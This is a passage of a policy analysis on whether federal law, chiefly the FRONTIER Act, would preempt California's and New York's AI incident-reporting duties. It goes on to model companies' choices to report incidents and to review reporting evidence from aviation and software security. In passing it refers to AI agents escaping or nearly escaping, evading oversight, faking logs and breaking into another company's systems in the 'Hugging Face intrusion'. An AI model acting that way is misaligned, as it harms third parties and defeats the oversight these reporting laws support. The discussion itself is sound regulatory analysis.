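The most immediate threat to state AI reporting laws is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties. Its prospects changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. She will have to reintroduce it, because pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act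 takes effect.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and a federal law can displace a state law in three ways. Congress can say so expressly. It can regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, as it did with radiation safety at nuclear power plants. Or the two laws can conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

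Only express preemption, where a federal law explicitly overrides state law, seriously threatens the state reporting duties today. Congress has not passed an AI safety statute, so federal law does not occupy the field, and a developer can report an accident to California without breaking federal law.

Obstruction could matter later if Congress created a voluntary scheme for reporting AI incidents. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal government had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not use state law to insist on airbags. A developer could argue by analogy that states may not make reporting compulsory. It would need evidence that Congress wanted reporting to stay voluntary, not just that Congress couldn't agree on anything stronger.

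An executive order can preempt state law only if a statute, a treaty or the Constitution gives the president authority to issue it with the force of law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court required, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the memorandum did not bind Texas. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

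### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order could not cancel state AI laws, so it directed federal agencies to pressure states over those laws.

An executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department's main court action so far came in April 2026, when it joined xAI's suit over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) shows that the department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not on preemption. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended discrimination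 but let them discriminate to promote diversity. Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent. The equal protection argument would not work against a duty to report accidents, because such a duty does not treat people differently by race or sex.

The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including those that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could easily put SB 53 in that category. But Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's federal moves mentions no published list, so the review, if Commerce finished it, had little public effect.

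Under the order, states with onerous AI laws were to lose access to the money left over from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme after networks were built. Such a funding condition leaves a state's law in force but makes it expensive to keep. The condition is open to legal challenge because conditions on federal grants must be clear, and the 2021 statute that created the programme does not mention AI regulation. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). New York's governor still signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

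The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This measure targets incident reporting most directly, but the commission regulates communications networks and has no obvious authority over the safety of AI models.

The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, which says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is also not a binding rule. The FTC's theory would be hard to apply to incident reports, because the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and a truthful, confidential report to a state office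 does not deceive anyone.

A White House letter may have been the most effective federal action against incident reporting. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had strong support in a state House committee but then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.

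### Failed attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The ban would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which its governor signed four months later, until 2035. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July 2025.

House Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the defence bill that Congress must pass each year. Kleinman objected in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* that the two subjects were unrelated. In December 2025, negotiators left the provision out of the final text, so the attempt failed without a separate vote.

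On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. House Republican leaders endorsed it, but AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that a bill would need Senate Democrats' support. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that the leaders hoped to attach preemption to a popular package of bills on children's online safety.

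### The bills of 2026

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, instead offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined incident reporting and audits with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. According to Trahan's office, it would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

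*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft overlapped with the work of as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

Two narrower bills cover only incidents. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. The other bill would create a voluntary programme under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

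| Proposal | Report due within | What developers would report | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | Bars laws on how companies build models for three years |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | 7 days | Security breaches, attempts to evade oversight and dangerous capabilities, for models that Commerce designates | None in its sponsor's description |
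| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333 | No deadline, because reporting is voluntary | Vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws | None in the committee's summary |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents, more widely defined than in the states | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

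The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a stronger reporting duty than either state has. It copies much of SB 53's wording but drops the requirement that somebody be hurt before a developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it once it had good reason to believe that its agents were responsible.

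Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who could require more information by regulation. A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day a report is late, even if it is too small for the states to fine. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue for penalties, so states would still get some information after losing their own rules.

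The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a dangerous model, including one that a company uses only internally. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and state what would end the order. An order issued before that finding would lapse within 45 days. The government could not use any other federal power, including export controls, for the same purpose on the same grounds.

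### What the FRONTIER Act would do to SB 53 and RAISE

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in its three subject areas. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it took effect in January 2026. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. A court might read "new" to mean "additional to the federal duties", which would cover all three laws. Sponsors' summaries do not bind courts, so Congress would do better to name the laws it means to displace.

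The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting system. If preemption applied from the first day, developers could go about six months without an operative duty to report incidents to any US authority. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal system opens.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the clause into a floor, preempting weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. The duty to report incidents in California's SB 53 would probably be preempted, because it has a longer deadline and a narrower definition than the July bill. New York's deadline is the same as the bill's, but its definition is as narrow as California's. Little would be lost if either state's duty were preempted,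 because the federal duty would cover more. The main benefit for the states is that they could go further, for example by requiring reports of near misses.

A federal floor would still produce disputes. A state law might have a shorter deadline than the federal one but cover fewer incidents, and courts would need to know whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. A revised bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes some bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

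### How the states make room for a federal scheme

Both state laws let the responsible office accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme, so developers could avoid reporting twice even without preemption. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would have to designate the scheme by regulation, and the scheme's purpose must be to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer would then declare to the office that it will follow the federal scheme instead.

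The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules should qualify in both California and New York. The reporting deadline in Moran's bill meets California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit, so New York might not accept it. A purely voluntary programme would be a poor substitute because a developer could comply without reporting anything.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not qualify either. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties, including any duty to report incidents, and it cannot preempt state law because it is not a federal law.

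### One national rule or several

Industry's main argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow many different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of a short incident report that only a few companies might ever have to file.

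California's and New York's reporting duties conflict only slightly, and their equivalence clauses could remove most of the duplication once a federal scheme exists. The burden on companies could grow if New York's office expands the state's reporting duty by rule or if more states write their own definitions. A company would then have to classify one event under several legal definitions while its staff were still trying to contain it.

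A stronger argument for a national reporting duty is that an escaped agent can attack computers in any state, and the federal government is better placed to warn other developers and compare a report with intelligence about foreign hackers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a reason to create a federal duty, but it does not require Congress to abolish the state ones.

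Supporters of the state laws fear losing the only US reporting duties in exchange for a promise. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers who opposed the three-year ban in a letter of 16 June, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. So far the loss of information would be modest, since California considered even the Hugging Face intrusion too minor to report. The loss of New York's power to write broader rules would matter more. The FRONTIER Act's definitions come from the states, which suggests that Congress benefits when states legislate first.

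OpenAI has asked for binding federal rules, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (9 September 2026). It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. These requests are compatible if federal law sets a minimum, but strengthening SB 53 would achieve little if Congress then preempted it.

Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Complying with the federal law would then usually satisfy the weaker state laws, so companies would have little reason to fear them. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at the same panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. The two positions are fairly close on incident reporting, where the state laws already resemble each other.

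## Why a legal duty could reduce or increase voluntary reporting

A duty to report, whether from Congress, a state or the EU, increases what public bodies know only if it brings in more information than it leads companies to withhold. Economists have studied the choice between reporting and staying silent for decades, often with polluters in mind. Their basic model needs only a few additions to fit AI incidents.

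### The basic model

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who has done something harmful and can either report it or hope that nobody finds out. Reporting brings a certain penalty, *r*. Silence brings a larger penalty, *s*, but only if the authorities discover the act, which happens with probability *p*. The person reports if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

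People report only if the penalty for those who report (*r*) is no greater than the chance of discovery (*p*) times the penalty for silence (*s*). If the authorities set *r* equal to *p* × *s*, everyone in the model reports. The law deters as well as before because the average penalty is the same, and the authorities no longer need to investigate those who report.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that self-reporting leads to more cleanup. In his model, companies that report always repair the damage when that is worthwhile, while silent companies do so only if they are caught. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, a silent developer would probably still fix its own test environment, but the victim might not learn which of its passwords the agent had copied.

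In practice many people stay silent, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount for reporting may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk of staying silent. Some know they are unlikely to be caught, and others do not realise that they have done anything reportable. The last reason applies to AI developers, which do not always know what their agents have done.

The model also assumes that the authorities leave people alone once they have reported, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents and later received formal questions. A company that expects such questions will consider the work of answering them when deciding whether to report.

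### Lawsuits, reputation and outside help

For an AI developer, publicity may cost more than any fine. If a report leaks, victims may sue and customers may leave. But reporting can also bring help, such as a warning from the authorities that the same flaw has appeared elsewhere. With these additions, a company reports if

*r* + (*q* − *p*) × *D* − *B* ≤ *p* × *s*

where:

- *r* is the direct cost of reporting, including staff time, lawyers' fees and any fine for the conduct that the report reveals;
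- *D* is the damage from lawsuits and lost customers if the incident becomes public;
- *q* is the chance that it becomes public after a report;
- *p* is the chance that it comes out if the company stays silent;
- *B* is the value of outside help to the company;
- *s* is the penalty for failing to report.

The damage *D* counts only to the extent that a report makes publicity more likely, because a silent company also risks exposure.

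Take an invented example, in which a euro is worth a dollar. An incident would cost a developer 40 million if it became public. The chance of that is 20 per cent if the company stays silent and 50 per cent if it reports, since several public offices may see the report. Reporting takes work worth 1 million and brings help worth 2 million. The net cost of reporting, in millions, is

1 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 40 − 2 = 11

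If the maximum fine is €300 million, as in the EU for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a company with a 0.2 chance of being fined for staying silent would pay up to 0.2 × €300 million = €60 million on average, so it reports. If the maximum is $1 million, as in California, it would pay up to $0.2 million on average, so it does not report.

Even tripling the small fine would not change the company's decision. If confidentiality kept a report from making publicity more likely, the company would report without any fine, because the help it would get is worth more than the work of reporting. The company would also report despite the small fine if the damage to its reputation with customers from a cover-up would cost it a further 60 million, because silence would then cost 0.2 × (1 + 60) = 12.2 million. Under California's law, the decision therefore depends on what the company expects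 from courts and customers.

The large fine matters less than it seems to, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate. In this example, the penalty outweighs the cost of reporting only if the company expects a fine of at least 55 million.

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) reaches a similar result for computer security. In its model, a company that reports a breach bears the full cost of disclosure, and an audit always finds an unreported breach. Companies report only if the chance of an audit is at least the cost of disclosure divided by the sum of that cost and the penalty. With a disclosure cost of 40 million, the chance must be at least 12 per cent under the €300 million fine and 98 per cent under the $1 million fine.

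Their model also explains why a duty may be worth having even if reporting doesn't benefit the company that reports. The authority uses each report to advise other companies, so every company gains most if the others report and it does not. Laube and Böhme find that a duty backed by audits lowers total costs when a breach at one company easily spreads to others, disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches and the authority is good at passing on lessons. Frontier developers have much to learn from one another's failures, but it is less clear that disclosure costs them little or that any authority is yet good at passing on lessons.

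### Serious events and near misses

People who argue about whether a legal duty to report reduces reporting often have different reports in mind. Some mean reports of events above the legal threshold, such as a death, while others mean reports of near misses below it, such as an agent that almost escaped. A duty can increase reports of deaths while reducing reports of near misses, and a single total would hide the change.

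The law penalises a company for not reporting an event only if the event is above the threshold. A near miss is below the threshold, so *s* is zero and the size of the maximum fine does not directly affect whether the company reports it. A duty can still affect near-miss reports by changing the other terms of the inequality or what the company knows.

Suppose a near miss would cost a company 10 million if it became public. The company trusts the body that receives its voluntary reports, and puts the chance of publicity at 25 per cent if it reports and 20 per cent if it stays silent. If the work of reporting still costs 1 million and the help it brings is still worth 2 million, reporting has a net cost of 1 + 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −0.5 million, so the company reports. Then a new law, which does not mention near misses, makes the same body collect compulsory reports and lets it share what it receives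 with prosecutors. The chance of publicity after a report rises to 50 per cent, the net cost rises to 2 million, and the company stops reporting near misses.

When an event is near the threshold, the company must guess whether the law covers it. In the example of the 40 million incident, the €300 million fine would make reporting worthwhile even if the company saw only a one-in-five chance that the law covered the event, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 300 is 12 million. A vague definition backed by a large fine can therefore lead companies to report events that the law may not cover. With a $1 million fine, the company can safely treat every doubtful event as not covered.

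Kaplow and Shavell note that it may not be worth making people report acts whose harm is below some threshold, because processing reports costs money. That is a reason not to punish people for failing to report small events, but a weak reason not to collect reports of near misses, because in their model a report mainly saves the authorities the cost of an investigation. The model leaves out the value of learning from reports, and people can learn as much from a near miss that harmed nobody as from an accident.

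### How a duty can reduce reporting

Companies may fear that the authorities will use shared information against them. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewing company Coors found, during a costly environmental review, that beer spilled at its plant in Golden, Colorado, was causing harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors told the state's health department, which would never have known of the problem otherwise, the department sought more than $1 million in fines. An AI developer that reports a near miss may likewise supply evidence that it broke its own safety framework, a violation that California can penalise.

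A legal duty could also lead lawyers to take over a company's response to incidents, shifting the focus from what went wrong to what the company must admit. In computer security, lawyers now dominate the response to cyberattacks, partly because they claim they can keep the findings confidential, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). They can't always do so. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* describes a ruling that Clark Hill, a law firm that had suffered a breach, could not use legal privilege to withhold an expert's analysis of it. After a similar ruling in a class action, lawyers further restricted written reports and recommendations from outside investigators, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

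If AI developers did the same, they would still report serious events, but in little detail, and they might not write down near misses at all. However, the lawyers in these cases were guarding against private lawsuits, which companies face with or without a duty to report. A duty to report confidentially should add less to their caution than the risk of lawsuits already has.

A statutory definition of reportable events can also become the limit of what a company shares. Compliance staff have a list of events they must report, and reporting anything else needs a justification. A company that volunteers one near miss may have to explain why it did not report others. This would reduce near-miss reports but have little effect on reports of serious events.

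The most worrying possibility is that a legal duty to report could make companies look less hard for problems. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a company that can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. When disclosure is voluntary, the company can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. A mandatory rule makes it publish bad results too, so research is worth less to the company and it does less of it, and the public may end up knowing less. The effect disappears if the company must compensate everyone its product harms, because customers then no longer need the information.

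Pfaff and Sanchirico add that an internal investigation makes the authorities more likely to learn of a problem. A developer that searches old logs for signs of misbehaviour may create a record that a regulator or plaintiff later demands. Developers want their models to work, so they have strong reasons of their own to test them. They have less reason to search logs from finished experiments, so they are more tempted not to look.

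By contrast, Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015) predicts that companies under a duty to report will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. The predictions probably differ because Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company has to disclose only what it knows, whereas Laube and Böhme assume that an authority conducting audits cannot tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, and so fines both.

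The reporting deadline in California's AI law runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company has nothing to report until it discovers one. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and evaluate their models, which makes deliberate ignorance riskier. If the theory is right, companies are more likely to avoid looking for incidents under California's law than under the EU's.

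### How a duty can increase reporting

When reporting is voluntary, an honest company can look more dangerous than a silent competitor, because customers cannot tell whether the competitor had no incidents, failed to notice them or hid them. If everyone must report, admitting an incident no longer singles a company out, and a leak should do less damage. This helps only with events the law covers, and competitors can still keep quiet about near misses.

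A duty also gives staff a reason to escalate. An engineer who notices faked logs on a Friday evening may hesitate to disturb a manager if they merely seem odd, but not if the law requires a report within 72 hours. To meet such deadlines, a company has to tell its staff whom to alert, and they will probably pass on some near misses as well. The company will then know about more problems, though it need not tell anyone outside about the near misses. Staff who caused a problem may still keep quiet. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that schemes rewarding companies for reporting often protect the employees involved too, but that schemes for employees who report on their own are rare.

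A company that expects the Commission to ask about an incident may prefer to disclose it first, in its own words, and perhaps avoid a formal request. This can work for near misses too, because the Commission can also ask about less serious incidents. In the near-miss example, reporting cost 2 million once companies had to fear that their reports would spread. If the prospect of questions raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 40 per cent, that cost would fall to zero, just enough for the company to report again. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to request information.

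### Predictions that evidence can test

| Response to a legal duty | Reports of events above the threshold | Reports of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies fear that shared facts will be used against them | Fall where the penalty for silence is small | Fall |
| Lawyers take over | Similar number, with less detail | Fall |
| Companies report only what the definition requires | Little change | Fall |
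| Companies look less hard for problems | Fall | Fall |
| Competitors must report too | Rise | Little change |
| Staff escalate more | Rise | Rise only if the company chooses to share what it learns |
| Companies expect a formal demand | Rise | Rise where the regulator can ask about near misses |

The number of reports of serious incidents will not show which of these responses is strongest, because a rise might only mean that more incidents occurred. Near-miss reports are more informative, especially if the same company sends them both to the regulator in Brussels, which can demand information, and to the one in Sacramento, which cannot. If fear of a formal demand matters most, the company would probably share more near misses with the Brussels regulator.

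Researchers could check whether companies are looking less hard for incidents by tracking the share that outsiders discover before the developer does. A growing share would suggest that companies were either missing incidents or hiding them, and researchers would need the companies' internal records to tell which.

Outsiders will struggle to make these comparisons because the reports are confidential. California's annual summaries will cover critical safety incidents, but the law does not require the state to publish how many near misses companies report voluntarily.

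## Evidence from aviation, cybersecurity and environmental law

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether a duty to report displaces voluntary reporting. Pilots, software researchers and factory owners have worked under comparable rules for longer, and studies have counted their reports. These counts can rise because people become more candid, because more goes wrong, or because a law adds to the list of reportable events. Reports from Belgium's air traffic controllers rose by 62 per cent between 2015 and 2016, and *Safety culture*, by their employer skeyes, attributes part of the rise to an EU regulation that had widened the list.

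### Voluntary reports to NASA

In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that it discussed only inside the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In December a TWA flight got into similar trouble and hit a hillside on its approach to Washington. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a talk by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, gives the death toll as 92 and traces the first US reporting system to the crash.

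The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, opened a safety reporting programme in May 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system could work only if somebody else received the reports. The FAA then asked the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's reason: its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

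NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and two analysts read the report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the strip of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the original report.

The reporter keeps the strip as proof of having reported. If the FAA later learns of the same event from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if:

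- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and has received more than two million in total. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but it had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. In one case that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway.

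The growth in reports is weak evidence of greater candour, because the number of reports also depends on how much people fly. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims that rest only on the number of reports. Researchers seldom know how many events went unreported. Collisions with wildlife are an exception. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91 per cent of those involving commercial aircraft, but reporting such a collision does not require a pilot to admit a mistake.

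The change from no reports under the FAA to hundreds a month under NASA is better evidence that the recipient matters. But the FAA's programme had only six months to attract reports, and NASA's also offered immunity to people who reported. Nobody tested NASA's programme without immunity, so the effect of changing the recipient cannot be isolated. AOPA credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on the immunity despite bureaucratic resistance.

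Air traffic controllers later showed that they would report to the FAA under the right conditions. The FAA, which employs most US controllers, set up a separate voluntary programme for them called ATSAP, and their union helps review the reports. According to Flight Safety Foundation figures, controllers sent NASA at most 1,689 reports directly in any year from 2001 to 2011, whereas ATSAP received 8,474 in 2010 alone. Direct reports to NASA fell to 56 in 2011 because controllers had moved to another channel, not because they had stopped reporting.

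The FAA's official count of air traffic controllers' errors rose by 53 per cent from 2009 to 2010. Experts told a Senate subcommittee that they could not say whether controllers were making more mistakes or reporting them better (Spence, 2011, *What's behind jump in controller errors?*).

### Denmark's compulsory reports

In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of reports made under a voluntary system. Airlines complained, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to Christensen. Accident investigators had also stopped passing on supplementary information, which may account for part of the drop. Still, this is a fairly direct example of people reporting less once they learn that outsiders can read their reports.

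Parliament changed the law in 2001. Pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports now had to report safety problems, and anyone who failed to do so risked a fine. In return the law gave individual reporters strong protection. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the main terms:

- The state may not prosecute people, and employers may not discipline them, on the basis of an event that they report within 72 hours.
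- The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- The reports are exempt from the freedom-of-information law.
- An official who breaks the guarantee of confidentiality commits an offence.

Denmark's aviation authority both receives the reports and enforces aviation law, so Denmark relied on a legal ban, whereas the United States had relied on a separate agency. Despite the immunity, an employer may retrain a controller or take one off duty if the report reveals a lack of competence, as long as the purpose is safety rather than punishment.

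In the best-known figure from Denmark, controllers at the air traffic control company Naviair filed 980 reports in the first year of a new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before. The figure appears in a report on "just culture" by the Global Aviation Information Network (GAIN), an industry group. GAIN adds that the 15 earlier reports all concerned aircraft that had come too close to each other, and that the new system received only 40 to 50 reports of that kind. Most of the other 930 or so described events that controllers had not previously reported, such as equipment faults and departures from procedure. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other therefore roughly tripled.

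Pilots already had a reporting system, so their numbers before and after the change are easier to compare. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization, says that reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75 per cent in the system's first two years. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and still averaged about 3,700 a year by 2007, so the increase lasted beyond the early years.

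These reports helped the authority find hazards. Many described aircraft that had strayed onto a runway or nearly done so. Analysts found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying and was concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights.

Denmark's experience shows that reporting, including of near misses, can increase greatly under a legal duty to report. It does not show that the duty caused the increase, because Denmark introduced the immunity, the confidentiality and the fines together. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who told people what had happened as a result of their reports. People may have reported more simply because someone was now paying attention to their reports.

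New Zealand, a rough comparison, also made reporting compulsory, but it allowed prosecutors to use a report if the reporter had caused "unnecessary danger". According to GAIN, the country's aviation authority believed that New Zealand's laws against carelessness made many people hesitate to report. The authority's impression isn't backed by figures, but it suggests that the protections explain much of the Danish system's success.

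Danish controllers also had a reason to report that did not depend on trust. When two aircraft come too close, the pilots may notice as well as the controller. If a pilot reports the controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only if he or she has reported it too.

### China's rule on software flaws

China also made reporting compulsory but gave reporters no comparable protection. Since September 2021, companies that do business there have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about flaws in their software within 48 hours of discovering them. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares this information with the police ministry and the national centre for computer emergencies, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review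 Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that this service exploits flaws reported to the government.

Analysts feared that Chinese researchers would therefore stop reporting flaws to foreign software makers. The loss would be serious, because Chinese researchers accounted for 27 per cent of the flaws reported to Apple, Android and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*.

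An early case seemed to confirm the fear. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software inside millions of devices, and privately told the volunteers who maintain it, which is normal good practice. The ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told it about the flaw promptly.

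*Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) tested whether disclosure fell, using the public credits that software makers give to people who report flaws. It searched records from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 for a drop in Chinese credits at three dates: when a draft of the rule became public in July 2020, when the government published the final version in July 2021, and when it took effect that September.

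Apple's and VMware's credits to Chinese organisations showed no significant change. Red Hat's showed none at any of the three dates, and F5 had credited no Chinese organisations to begin with. Microsoft's monthly credits to Chinese organisations, however, fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. A statistical model based on earlier months and on Microsoft's credits to everyone else predicted 549 credits to Chinese organisations after the drop. The actual number was 213, a shortfall of 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 37 to 86 per cent.

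The timing suggests another cause, because the drop came more than a year before the rule took effect and just after the US government put the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 on a trade blacklist. Qihoo had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits in Microsoft's records before July 2020, and it earned 11 afterwards. Tencent's credits also fell, from 190 to 11, but this happened some months later. Two smaller Chinese companies more than doubled theirs. Scott and colleagues conclude that Qihoo's legal position explains most of the decline.

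Even Qihoo's researchers may not have stopped reporting flaws. The number of flaws credited to individuals, to companies of unknown nationality or to nobody rose by about as much as the Chinese credits fell, so researchers and Microsoft may have agreed to leave out the name. The data also cover less than a year under the rule, and they show when a software maker published a flaw rather than when it heard about it.

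Later evidence is inconclusive. China's national vulnerability database, which relies on voluntary reports, published fewer flaws after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think it more likely that the database was waiting for a fix before publishing each flaw than that it was losing voluntary reports to the compulsory channel. War on the Rocks reports that the leading Chinese contributors to the foreign companies changed after 2021, which could reflect the rule, the US sanctions or people changing jobs.

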